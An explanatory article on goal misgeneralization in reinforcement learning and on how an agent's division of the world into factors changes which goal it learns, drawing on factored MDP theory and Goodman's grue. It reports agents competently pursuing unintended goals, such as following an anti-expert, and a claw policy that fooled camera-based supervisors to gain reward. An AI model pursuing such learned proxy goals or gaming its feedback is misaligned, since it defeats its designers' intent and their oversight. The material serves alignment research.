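# Goal misgeneralization and the choice of factors: how an agent's division of the world shapes the goal it learns

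## What is goal misgeneralization, and what does it mean to divide the world into factors?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a system that received correct feedback during training stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent receives observations and rewards rather than an explicit goal, and any goal it pursues must depend on things it can tell apart, such as the colour of an object or the height of a paddle in a video game. Each such variable in a description of the world is a factor, and the set of factors an agent uses to represent its situation is its decomposition of the world. Designers sometimes build in the decomposition, but in other agents,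 such as neural networks that learn from raw pixels, it forms during training without anyone choosing it.

### States, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical model of such an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, one for every way the environment can be, and a set of actions. A transition function P(x′ | x, a) gives the probability that the environment moves from state x to state x′ when the agent takes action a, and a reward function R(x, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the present state and action are assumed to be enough to predict the next state, without any earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected total reward. Future rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is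 multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1.

Training adjusts the policy to raise that total in some collection of situations. Deployment comes afterwards, when people use the agent, often in situations that training did not contain. This clean break between the two is a simplification, since an agent that keeps learning while in use has no such break. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) openly adopt the same simplification in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

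Training gives feedback only on what the policy does in the situations it meets during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a neural network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the system's inductive biases (its tendencies to favour some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the parameters' random starting values.

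### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it did not know at the start. During training, it learned to follow an expert, a second player that visited the spheres in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed that player too, avoiding obstacles as well as before but collecting one negative reward after another, even though its observations included the reward it was getting. The designers had rewarded only the correct order in training, as they intended, but the agent had learned to follow its partner.

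*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including a game-playing agent that runs past the coin it was supposed to collect. In the paper's definition, an agent is trained on a reward R, which expresses the intended goal, and then placed in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′, which expresses the learned goal.

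Shah and colleagues extend this definition to all learning systems. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Otherwise they count the case as a failure of capability. Neither definition requires the system to represent its goal, let alone desire it, because the learned goal is a description of what the behaviour accomplishes.

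"Low reward" is still somewhat vague. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that a result well short of the best possible one can still be beneficial, and they propose drawing the line at the value people would get if they deployed no agent at all. They are writing about catastrophes from misaligned AI in general, but the same line works for the spheres. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert ended far below zero.

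Langosco and colleagues also define "appears to optimise", using a comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018). They compare how probable the observed behaviour would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions, with how probable it would be if it came from a device, which is a rule from inputs to outputs with no goal. A policy then shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device and a strong go program as something that tries to win, while a thermostat is a borderline case.

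Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a small grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.067 to one that got stuck when the starting point moved. The candidate goals were the individual squares of the grid, so the method could identify only a location as the learned goal, not a colour. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments, and in their video-game experiments the researchers proposed a learned goal after watching what the agent did.

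The policy that got stuck is an example of capability failure, in which an agent no longer does anything competent outside its training situations. Shah and colleagues also produced one with the sphere agent by flipping its view upside down, after which it stayed in one spot near the top of the map. The difference affects how one should respond to a failure. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts how much reward those results will bring. Better predictions of results should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

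Goal misgeneralization is different from reward misspecification. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that the rewards it assigns fail to match what its designer wants. In an example they cite, people tried to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw, judging its behaviour on camera. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it and it scored well. Under goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues note, the agent scores badly on its training reward once the situation changes, so a more careful reward for visiting spheres in order would not have helped. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that real systems have both faults at once.

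### A state as a list of variables

The definition of an MDP leaves open what a state consists of. One can treat states as bare items on a numbered list, and for small problems that works. In 1995 Boutilier and colleagues proposed describing large problems through variables instead, an idea that Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, develop in detail. In a factored MDP a state is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one entry for each factor, and the transition probability is a product with one term for each factor:

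P(x′ | x, a) = ∏ᵢ P(x′ᵢ | uᵢ, a)

The symbol uᵢ stands for the present values of the parents of factor i, which are the few factors that directly influence its next value. The reward is a sum:

R(x, a) = ∑ⱼ Rⱼ(wⱼ, a)

Each term of the sum depends only on wⱼ, the present values of a small group of factors.

Guestrin and colleagues illustrate this with an administrator who must keep a network of computers running. If the network is a ring of four machines, each either working or failed, it has 16 possible states. At each step, the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. A rebooted machine is sure to work at the next step. The chance that any other machine will work depends on its current condition and that of the machine before it in the ring.

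| Machine now | Machine before it | Chance of working at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 |
| working | failed | 0.475 |
| failed | working | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

Suppose machine 1 has failed and the other three work. If the administrator does nothing, the probability that all four work at the next step is 0.0475 × 0.475 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 2 per cent. Rebooting machine 1 replaces the first number with 1 and raises the product to about 43 per cent. The administrator earns money for each working machine at each step, so each term of the reward depends on a single factor.

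This format is appealing because it is compact. A plain table of transitions for the ring needs 16 × 16 entries for each action. Forty machines would have about a trillion states, but the same four numbers for each machine, plus the rule about reboots, would still describe them completely. Guestrin and colleagues computed approximate solutions for problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, note that learning algorithms that exploit factors also often need exponentially fewer samples than algorithms that treat each state as a unit.

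The reward formula is the more interesting half for the study of goals because it lists the factors on which the intended goal depends, in this case the condition of each machine. An agent that learns from reward alone never sees this list. It sees the total reward at each step and has to work out what determines that total in terms of its own factors.

### Objects with properties

Unlike a network of machines, a camera image isn't already divided into separate things, so much recent work gives the agent an object-centric representation, which describes the scene as objects with properties instead of a grid of pixels. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008), an early source of this idea in reinforcement learning, introduced the object-oriented MDP. The designer defines classes of objects and the attributes of each class. An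 object's state is the set of its attribute values, and the state of the world is the union of the states of all its objects. What happens next depends on relations between objects, such as one touching another, and the rules apply to whole classes.

Their main example is a taxi on a grid that must pick up a passenger and drop the passenger at a destination. The taxi, passenger and destination each have coordinates, the passenger also has an attribute for being inside the taxi, and there are 26 pieces of wall. An agent that represents the world as objects can learn once that driving north into a wall leaves the taxi where it is. An agent whose factors are the taxi's two coordinates and a pair of yes-or-no variables has to relearn the effect of walls at different places. On a five-by-five grid, the object-based agent needed 529 steps to find an optimal policy and the factor-based agent needed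 1,676. On a ten-by-ten grid, they needed 821 and 19,866. Both agents explored in the same style, so most of the gap probably comes from the representation. However, the researchers wrote the classes and relations by hand, and they measured how fast each agent learned the task, not whether the two would pursue different goals in a changed world.

Current systems usually get their objects from a detector that takes in the image and returns each object's type, position and velocity. Someone still has to decide how to represent these properties. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on 13 Atari games with the same objects, giving positions relative either to the screen or to a chosen object, typically the player's own figure. On a scale where 1 marks human level, the average score over the middle half of the results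 rose from 0.54 with screen positions to 1.10 with relative ones. An agent that saw only pixels scored 0.69, higher than the agent given screen positions. These scores, too, measure competence, so they don't show which goal each agent learned.

### Spurious factors

Suppose every machine in the administrator's network has a green lamp that is lit while the machine runs. Throughout training, reward rises with the number of lit lamps, although it depends only on the machines running. The company then buys new machines whose lamps run on batteries and stay lit after a crash. An agent that had learned to keep lamps lit would maintain the old machines as skilfully as before but would not fix the new ones when they crashed. The lamp is a spurious factor because it correlates with reward in training but does not produce it, so the correlation can fail later.

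"Spurious" has a stricter meaning in statistics. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the conventional definition as a non-causal correlation that arises by chance or from a third variable that drives the other two. The lamp qualifies, since the running machine causes both the light and the reward. So does the link between the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, since the moon's phase governs both. Changing the light would not move the sea, but the link is stable, so a forecaster could use it. A spurious factor does harm only when a new situation breaks its correlation with the reward. Bell and Wang's survey of the machine-learning literature found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by what it did in practice, for example whether it was relevant to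 the task or held up on unseen data.

Language-model agents also learn to rely on spurious factors. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each input into causal features and a spurious attribute. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematical ones. In one run, they put a meaningless source tag in front of the factual questions only. When tested on a separate set of school mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web on 40.1 per cent of problems with the tag and 0.9 per cent without it. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0 per cent with the tag, 84.4 without), so the agent relied on a spurious factor but did not show the collapse in reward that goal misgeneralization requires.

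If designers know which factors are spurious, they can withhold them from the agent. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that divides the state into a core part and a spurious part and gives the policy only the core part, so the agent cannot use the spurious part as a shortcut. Somebody has to make that division correctly beforehand, and an agent that forms its own factors from pixels has no list of factors for designers to edit.

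Work on learned goals has more often varied the training than the factors. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compare agents that learned from images in over a hundred different training sequences, and ask how one could predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training history. One can also keep the reward and data the same and vary the factors, to test whether agents that divide the world differently learn different goals.

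## Why does the choice of factors change which goals fit the training reward?

Four objects are enough to show the effect: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In training, an agent that collects objects has met only the red square, which earned a reward of 1, and the blue circle, which earned 0. The obvious factors for describing the objects are colour and shape. But a third factor, "match", also divides them into two pairs. It is true of the red square and the blue circle and false of the other two.

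| Object | Colour | Shape | Match | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | red | square | yes | 1 |
| red circle | red | circle | no | not shown |
| blue square | blue | square | no | not shown |
| blue circle | blue | circle | yes | 0 |

Any two of these factors identify every object. For example, a red object that doesn't match must be the red circle. So the same world can be described completely in three ways: by colour and shape, by colour and match, or by shape and match.

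With colour and shape as factors, two single-factor goals fit the training rewards, "red" and "square", and they disagree about both unseen objects. With colour and match, only "red" fits, because match has the same value for both training objects and so cannot account for their different rewards. With shape and match, only "square" fits, for the same reason. If the designers wanted squares, then given the same data and reward, the agent with shape and match would learn the intended goal, the agent with colour and match would learn to pursue red objects, and the agent with colour and shape could learn either goal. Training never included a distinguishing situation, such as a choice between a red circle and a blue square.

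The effect depends on a preference for goals that involve few factors. If an agent can combine both of its factors, each description can express the same four goals that fit the data: red things, squares, things that are both, and things that are at least one of the two. The decomposition therefore changes which goals are simple, but not which are possible. Neural networks tend to learn some solutions rather than others, but the number of factors is only a rough proxy for this tendency, and experiments are needed to determine whether an agent that learns from pixels will learn a goal based on colour or shape.

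### When "match" is the intended goal

Suppose instead that the designers want matching objects, so the red square and the blue circle both earn 1 and the other two earn 0. For an agent with match among its factors, this goal is as simple as "red". Consider an agent that has colour and shape, and that values an object by adding a number c for its colour to a number s for its shape. Whatever the numbers are,

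[c(red) + s(square)] + [c(blue) + s(circle)] = [c(red) + s(circle)] + [c(blue) + s(square)]

because the same four numbers appear on both sides. The left side is the total value of the matching objects and the right side is the total value of the others. If both matching objects were worth more than both others, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. It does not help to show the agent all four objects with their rewards. The sum that comes closest to those rewards, by least squares, gives every object a value of 1/2.

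Most learning systems can do more than add. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what happens with kernel models, which predict the value of a new input from its similarity to training inputs and which approximate neural networks under certain conditions. In their setting, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components, such as colour or shape, they have in common. With two components, the model's output for a training object is

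f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

The last term is a separate correction for each combination, so the model can fit any training rewards. But the model has no correction for a combination absent from training, so its output there is just f₁ + f₂.

This makes match hard to generalise. Suppose training shows the red square (1), the red circle (0) and the blue square (0), but leaves out the blue circle, which should also earn 1. Without any corrections, the values of the red square and blue circle must add up to the same total as those of the red circle and blue square, so the blue circle's value is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the simplest version of the kernel model, corrections raise that value towards 0 but never above it. So although the model fits its training data perfectly, it values the blue circle no more highly than the objects that earn nothing.

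Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained several kinds of deep network on pairs of images and found that sums of this kind predicted the networks' outputs well. But such sums can solve the tasks in that test, so the result doesn't prove that a deep network would fail on match. The researchers also expect that other ways of learning could avoid the limits of kernel models.

### How many ways are there to divide a world?

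*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives a general definition of a division into factors. A factor is a way of sorting all the states into two or more groups. A set of factors is a factorization if, for every choice of one group from each factor, exactly one state belongs to all the chosen groups. Colour and shape meet this condition, since "red" and "circle" together leave only the red circle. The definition also allows a trivial factorization, a single factor that puts each state in its own group.

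For four states, we can count the others by placing the states in a two-by-two grid whose rows are the values of one factor and whose columns are the values of the other. There are 4! = 24 ways to fill the grid. Swapping the two rows, swapping the two columns, or exchanging rows with columns only relabels the factorization, so each factorization appears 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times. That leaves 24 / 8 = 3 factorizations, which are the descriptions above.

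Eight states allow two kinds of grid:

- **One two-valued and one four-valued factor.** There are 8! = 40,320 ways to fill a two-by-four grid. Reordering the rows and columns repeats each factorization 2! × 4! = 48 times, which leaves 840.
- **Three two-valued factors.** The grid is now a cube. Each factor's two values can swap places, and the three factors can change order, so each factorization appears 2³ × 3! = 48 times, which again leaves 840.

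The total is 1,680. Garrabrant's table lists 4 factorizations for four states and 1,681 for eight, each one more than the count here because the table includes the trivial factorization. The same calculation works for any number of states, and Garrabrant (2021) gives the general formula in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For sixteen states, which four yes-or-no variables can describe, the table lists 181,880,899,201 factorizations.

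The number of candidate goals also grows with the number of objects. Suppose the four objects each come in two sizes, making eight objects, and training again shows one object with reward and one without. There are 35 ways to split eight objects into two equal groups, and 20 of them separate the two training objects. Each of those 20 splits could be a single-factor goal that fits the data. An agent with three two-valued factors has between one and three of these splits among its factors, and its decomposition determines which ones.

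### Goodman's riddle

Most of these factorizations would seem bizarre to a person, but it is hard to justify the claim that a sensible agent would never use them, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s and 1950s. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time t was green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the grue hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

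Grue is an artificial compound with a date in it only in a language that starts from green and blue, as *Nelson Goodman* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, meaning blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone whose language starts from grue and bleen needs a date to define green, as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

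The four objects have the same structure, with match in place of "examined before t", because both training objects match. For an agent with colour and match, "square" means "red if it matches, blue if it doesn't", which is as contrived as grue. For an agent with shape and match, "red" means "square if it matches, circle if it doesn't". Garrabrant also builds a version of grue and bleen this way, using the colour of a symbol and whether it is a 0 or a 1, without mentioning time.

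An agent therefore cannot use simplicity alone to identify the goal its designers meant, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Goodman's own solution appealed to history. People have made many predictions with "green", both successful and unsuccessful, and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and takes precedence. This is a fair description of human practice, but a network at the start of training has no such history.

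### Can independent change pick out the right factors?

Another reply is that some vocabularies are privileged because their variables can change independently of one another. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends criteria based on interventions, which are deliberate changes to particular variables. The idea seems to work for the four objects. Painting a red square blue changes its colour but not its shape, and cutting it into a circle changes its shape but not its colour. Both operations change whether it matches. So with a brush and a knife, one can change colour and shape separately, but can change match only by changing one of them.

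But this result depends on the tools. Suppose the brush is replaced with a machine that changes colour and shape together, turning a red square into a blue circle and a red circle into a blue square. The machine changes colour but not match, and the knife does the reverse, so colour and match are now the factors that one can change separately, while shape changes with either tool. Objecting that the machine really performs two operations at once assumes that painting and cutting are the basic operations, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

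*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) examines a more general form of this problem. Peter Spirtes had shown that two sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends this result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term, and asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose between such sets.

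Philosophers have made a related argument about grue. If nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. A defender of grue can claim the reverse, that the emerald would have stayed grue and been blue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that the defender may believe that the colours of things depend on whether anyone observes them, which our general scientific knowledge counts against. Or the defender may agree with us about the world but have a very different idea of which possible worlds are similar to it. The defender then means something different by words like "would", and the disagreement is only verbal. This is a good answer for people who already know some physics. An agent that has met only red squares and blue circles has no comparable knowledge, so even if a privileged vocabulary exists, the agent's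 training may give it no way to find that vocabulary.

An agent that can act on its surroundings is better placed to separate them into factors. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent to find pairs of a feature and a policy, such that the policy changes that feature while changing the others as little as possible. In its experiments, this separated the independently controllable aspects of the environment without any outside reward. But a goal can also depend on things the agent cannot control. A follow-up, *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018), found that the earlier method ignored obstacles the agent could not control, and added a second network to represent them. An agent with only the original factors could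 not learn a goal that depended on where those obstacles were.

Another test of good factors might be whether they vary independently in the data. Suppose that 80 per cent of objects are red and 70 per cent are square, and that colour and shape are independent. Then 70 per cent of red objects match but only 30 per cent of blue ones do, so match depends on colour, and the test selects colour and shape as the factors. If the four kinds of object are equally common, though, any two of the three factors are independent of each other, and the test cannot choose between the pairs. Garrabrant mentions this case as a major obstacle to one application of the theory of factored sets. The training data in the example are even less helpful, because colour and shape are perfectly correlated and match does not vary.

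In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, given that both agents make the same predictions about some observations. The concept must account for every connection between the separate observations, and each observation alone must be enough to determine it. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any sufficiently large region is enough to determine the temperature, and once one knows it, the details of one region carry no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are sufficient and that no weaker ones are, provided that each agent's concepts explain the connections between the observations and that both agents split the observations in the same way.

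In a world that contains only red squares and blue circles, let the two observations be colour and shape. The distinction between the two kinds of object satisfies both conditions, since either observation reveals it and nothing else connects colour and shape. An agent that thinks of the distinction as "red or blue" and one that thinks of it as "square or circle" can therefore translate perfectly between their concepts. But this is guaranteed only for situations that both agents expect to occur. Neither expects a red circle, which the first agent would group with the red squares and the second with the blue circles.

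### Four ways a decomposition can go wrong

Even without a privileged vocabulary, we can compare a particular decomposition with a particular intended goal. The two can fail to fit in at least four ways, and each should lead to a different failure. The predictions below follow mostly from the arithmetic of the example, so they describe an idealised learner.

A missing factor is a variable that the intended goal depends on but the decomposition leaves out. Suppose the designers want squares but the agent perceives only colour. After training on the red square and the blue circle, it will collect red things, including red circles, as skilfully as before. Adding red circles with a reward of 0 to the training data changes this behaviour, but the agent still can't distinguish red squares from red circles. If half of the red objects are squares, it will come to expect a reward of 1/2 from every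 red object, and more examples will only make that estimate more exact. The designers can notice the problem because the agent's errors stop shrinking, whereas its predictions for the original two objects were perfect. A network that forms its own factors may start to represent shape once shape helps it predict the reward, as long as its input contains that information.

When a decomposition has merged factors, the agent treats two variables as one. For example, an agent might register only how many of the properties "red" and "square" an object has: two for a red square, one for a red circle or a blue square, and none for a blue circle. Higher counts went with reward in training, so the agent pursues them. If the designers wanted squares, the agent will still choose correctly when a red square is available, but it will be indifferent between a blue square and a red circle. An agent that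 lacked a factor for shape would instead choose the red circle every time.

Total cholesterol is a well-known case of merged factors in medicine. It combines a type that is thought to protect against heart disease with one that promotes it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that this ambiguity would remain even if a study had no random error and no confounding (hidden causes that influence both cholesterol and disease). Researchers have to measure the two types separately, because a larger sample of totals would not resolve the ambiguity.

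A surplus factor is an extra variable that fits the training reward as well as the intended one does. If an agent that represents both colour and shape is supposed to collect squares, but sees only red squares and blue circles in training, colour is a surplus factor. The predicted failure is that the agent competently pursues red things. Its choice of factors makes this possible, but its biases determine whether it happens. More data can fix the problem if they include a situation where colour and shape predict different rewards. A single red circle with a reward of 0 rules out "red", which another million red squares and blue circles would not do. Ruling out many surplus factors need not take much data either. If the factors' values in new objects are unrelated to the reward, each object rules out about half of the remaining factors, so ten objects reduce a thousand to about one.

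A factor can mislead a learner even when it fits only part of the training data. In one task from Lippl and Stachenfeld, each input had a context and two features, and each feature pointed to category 1 or category 2. The first feature gave the right answer in context 1, and the second gave it in context 2. The researchers left out of training every case in which the first feature pointed to category 2 and the second to category 1. Context alone then predicted the right answer in two-thirds of the remaining cases. Some kernel models relied on context, memorised the exceptions and got every held-out case wrong. When the researchers held back fewer cases, so that context predicted the right answer for only 9/16 of the training data, a much wider range of models learned the rule. Deep image networks also scored below chance when all of those cases were missing from training, and above chance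 when only some were. These systems were classifiers, not agents, but accuracy below chance suggests that a system has learned a wrong rule rather than no rule.

The remaining mismatch is a goal spread over several factors, and here the outcome depends on how the factors combine. If their contributions simply add up, an agent can learn the goal from relatively few examples. With 100 colours and 100 shapes there are 10,000 combinations, but 199 are enough in principle: one colour with every shape, and one shape with every colour. There can still be a distortion, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. They gave each component a hidden value from −4 to 4, made the correct answer the sum of the two values, and trained a kernel model only on pairs that included a 0. The model got all the training pairs right but shrank its answers for unseen pairs by a constant fraction,

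m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that training shows in every pairing and S is the weight that the model's representation gives to each single component, as opposed to their combination. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 2/3, so the model values an unseen pair worth 4 at about 2.7. An agent that chose by these values would prefer a familiar pair worth only 3. Raising p to 3 increases m to about 0.86 and the unseen pair's value to about 3.4, which reverses the choice.

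More data helps much less when the factors interact, as colour and shape do in match. Suppose each of the 100 colours has one partner shape, and only partners earn a reward. A kernel model of this kind can fit every pairing in its training data, but those examples don't determine which unseen pairings are partners. In the worst case, training has to cover all 10,000 combinations. An agent with "partner" as a factor could learn the same goal from two examples, one of each value.

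## What does the theory of factored decision processes say about a wrong factorization?

Most of the theory of factored MDPs concerns how quickly an agent can learn and plan. It treats a wrong factorization as a flaw in the agent's model of the world and measures the flaw by how much reward the agent loses because of it. The results also depend on assumptions about what the agent knows and observes, which matter as much as the bounds for the study of goals.

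### What a correct factorization saves

A world with ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A model without factors needs, for each action and current state, a probability for every next state. These probabilities add up to 1, so only 1,023 of them are free, and the model has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 parameters per action. If each variable has three parents among the ten, a factored model needs one probability per variable for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of its parents' values, which makes 80 parameters per action. A model with the wrong three parents for every variable also has 80, so compactness doesn't show that the factorization is right.

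*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) uses this saving to bound how long learning takes. Its algorithm keeps a count for each entry in the small probability tables instead of each state, and treats an entry as known once it has enough observations to estimate it accurately. The agent can always either earn near-optimal reward using the entries it knows or find a policy that is likely to reach an unknown one. The number of steps it needs is therefore polynomial in the number of parameters, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. The proof relies on a lemma that if two models have the same graph (the same parents for every variable) and nearly the same table entries, every policy earns nearly the same reward in both. The lemma doesn't cover models with different graphs.

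Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, bounded the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses while learning compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Any algorithm meant for all MDPs will, on some MDP with S states and A actions, have regret of at least the order of √(SAT) after T steps. It therefore needs on the order of S × A steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy. When the agent knows the graph, the sizes of the small tables replace S and A in the bound. One of their examples is a production line where a machine can influence only its direct neighbours within one step. A line of ten machines with three possible conditions each has 59,049 states, but each machine's next condition depends only on its own condition and its neighbours' conditions, which have at most 27 combinations.

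After learning a compact model, the agent still has to compute a good policy from it. In the ring of computers, a failure affects one neighbour at the next step and another at the step after that, so the long-run value of a state can depend on all the machines together. Guestrin and colleagues note that the computation needed for an exact solution can grow exponentially with the size of the compact description. They therefore approximate the value of a state by a weighted sum of functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. Kearns and Koller, like Osband and Van Roy, assume that the agent has a planner that works well enough. Deng, Devic and Juba (2022), in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*, removed that assumption for problems whose true values can be written as a suitable weighted sum of this kind.

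All of these guarantees take the factors as given, and those of Kearns and Koller and of Osband and Van Roy also require the graph. More cautious methods have the same limitation. Schnitzer and colleagues compute policies with a guaranteed reward even if each factor's transition probabilities take the worst values compatible with the data. This protects the agent against errors in those probabilities, but not against a parent missing from the graph.

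The assumption about reward is even stronger. In Osband and Van Roy's setting, the agent knows which factors each term of the reward depends on, and it observes each term separately. It is as if the network administrator received a separate payment for each machine, labelled with that machine's name. This agent could not mistake a lit lamp for a working machine, because it already knows what the reward depends on.

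### When the factorization is only roughly right

Few real problems split perfectly into factors. In *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when an agent treats a problem as factored although it isn't quite. They group the variables into components and estimate each component's transition probabilities from a chosen set of parent variables, holding all other variables at arbitrary default values. Multiplying these probabilities gives an approximate model of the whole problem.

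This model can be wrong for two reasons. One is that it ignores correlations between components. Suppose two machines share a fuse, so at the next step either both work or both fail, with probability 1/2 each. A model that treats them as independent assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations. The absolute errors in the four probabilities add up to 1.

The other reason is a missing parent. In the ring, a working machine's chance of working at the next step falls from 0.95 to 0.475 if the previous machine has failed. A model that drops this link and treats the previous machine as working by default predicts 0.95 in both cases. When the previous machine has failed, the model overstates the chance of "working" by 0.475 and understates the chance of "failed" by the same amount, for a total error of 0.95.

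Let Δᴾ be the largest such total over all states and actions. Let Δᴿ be the largest difference, again over all states and actions, between the true reward and the sum of the reward terms in the factored model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the agent's estimate of the optimal value of any action in any state is, with high probability, at most

ε + Δᴿ / (1 − γ) + γΔᴾ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the error that comes from having a limited number of samples. More data shrinks ε but leaves the other two terms unchanged.

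The 2024 version of the paper mistakenly defines Δᴾ as the largest error in the probability of any single next state. The proof requires the sum of the errors over all next states, and the formula is correct with that definition. The sum can be much larger than the largest single error. Suppose each next state consists of the colour of a light and the results of eight coin flips, and the model predicts the wrong colour because it leaves out the switch that controls the light. The model then spreads its probability over 256 states that can't occur and gives none to the 256 that can. No single probability is off by more than 1/256, but the errors add up to 2, the largest possible total.

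Even so, the bound is informative only when the errors are small. With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, and the formula multiplies Δᴿ by 10 and Δᴾ by 90, so a Δᴾ of about 0.11 makes the bound uninformative. An agent that acts on inaccurate values can also lose up to 2 / (1 − γ) times as much reward as the error in those values, which is 20 times in this case.

The reward gap, Δᴿ, measures some of the mismatches between goals and factors. If the designers reward matching objects, the best sum of a colour term and a shape term is 1/2 for every object, so Δᴿ is 1/2. The gap is also 1/2 if they reward squares and the model has only a colour factor. With γ = 0.9, either mismatch alone adds 5 to the permitted error, which is half of the highest possible value.

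Both gaps are maxima over every state, including those that training never visits, so a good fit to the training data doesn't limit them. Suppose one machine in the network never failed during training. A model that omits that machine's influence on the next one fits every observed transition as well as the true model does, but its predictions are off by a total of 0.95 once the machine fails. The reward gap can go undetected in the same way. A reward model based on lit lamps would match every reward in the administrator's training, but if all the new machines with battery-powered lamps crashed, it would predict full reward when the true reward is zero.

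A wrong factorization can be the better choice when data are scarce. Lu and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with four variables of five values each. They compared a model that treated all four variables as separate, one with two components, and one with no factorization. Over 200 trials, the fully factored model improved fastest but levelled off at the largest error, while the unfactored model improved slowest but levelled off at the smallest. The fully factored model was best with few samples, the two-component model with a moderate number, and the unfactored model with many.

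Lu and colleagues also applied the method to a wind farm's battery, dividing the problem into three components: wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge. The model ignored the weak influence of wind on the price. With 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, the factored method reduced penalty costs by 19.3 per cent compared with a model-based method that did not use factors. In the version published in 2025, they describe their algorithms as the first whose worst-case sample requirements for factored MDPs are nearly the best possible. So there is a sound reason to leave out weak links, but a link may look weak only because the situations in which it matters were rare in the data.

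### Which states can an agent safely merge?

An agent can also simplify its world by treating several states as one, which is called state abstraction. Merged factors are a special case, since an agent that registers only the number of desirable properties treats a red circle and a blue square as the same state. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the main kinds of abstraction in order, from the finest to the coarsest:

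| What the abstraction keeps | What two merged states must have in common |
|---|---|
| the model | for every action, the reward and the probability of moving to each merged group of states |
| all values | the value of every action under every policy |
| optimal values | the value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
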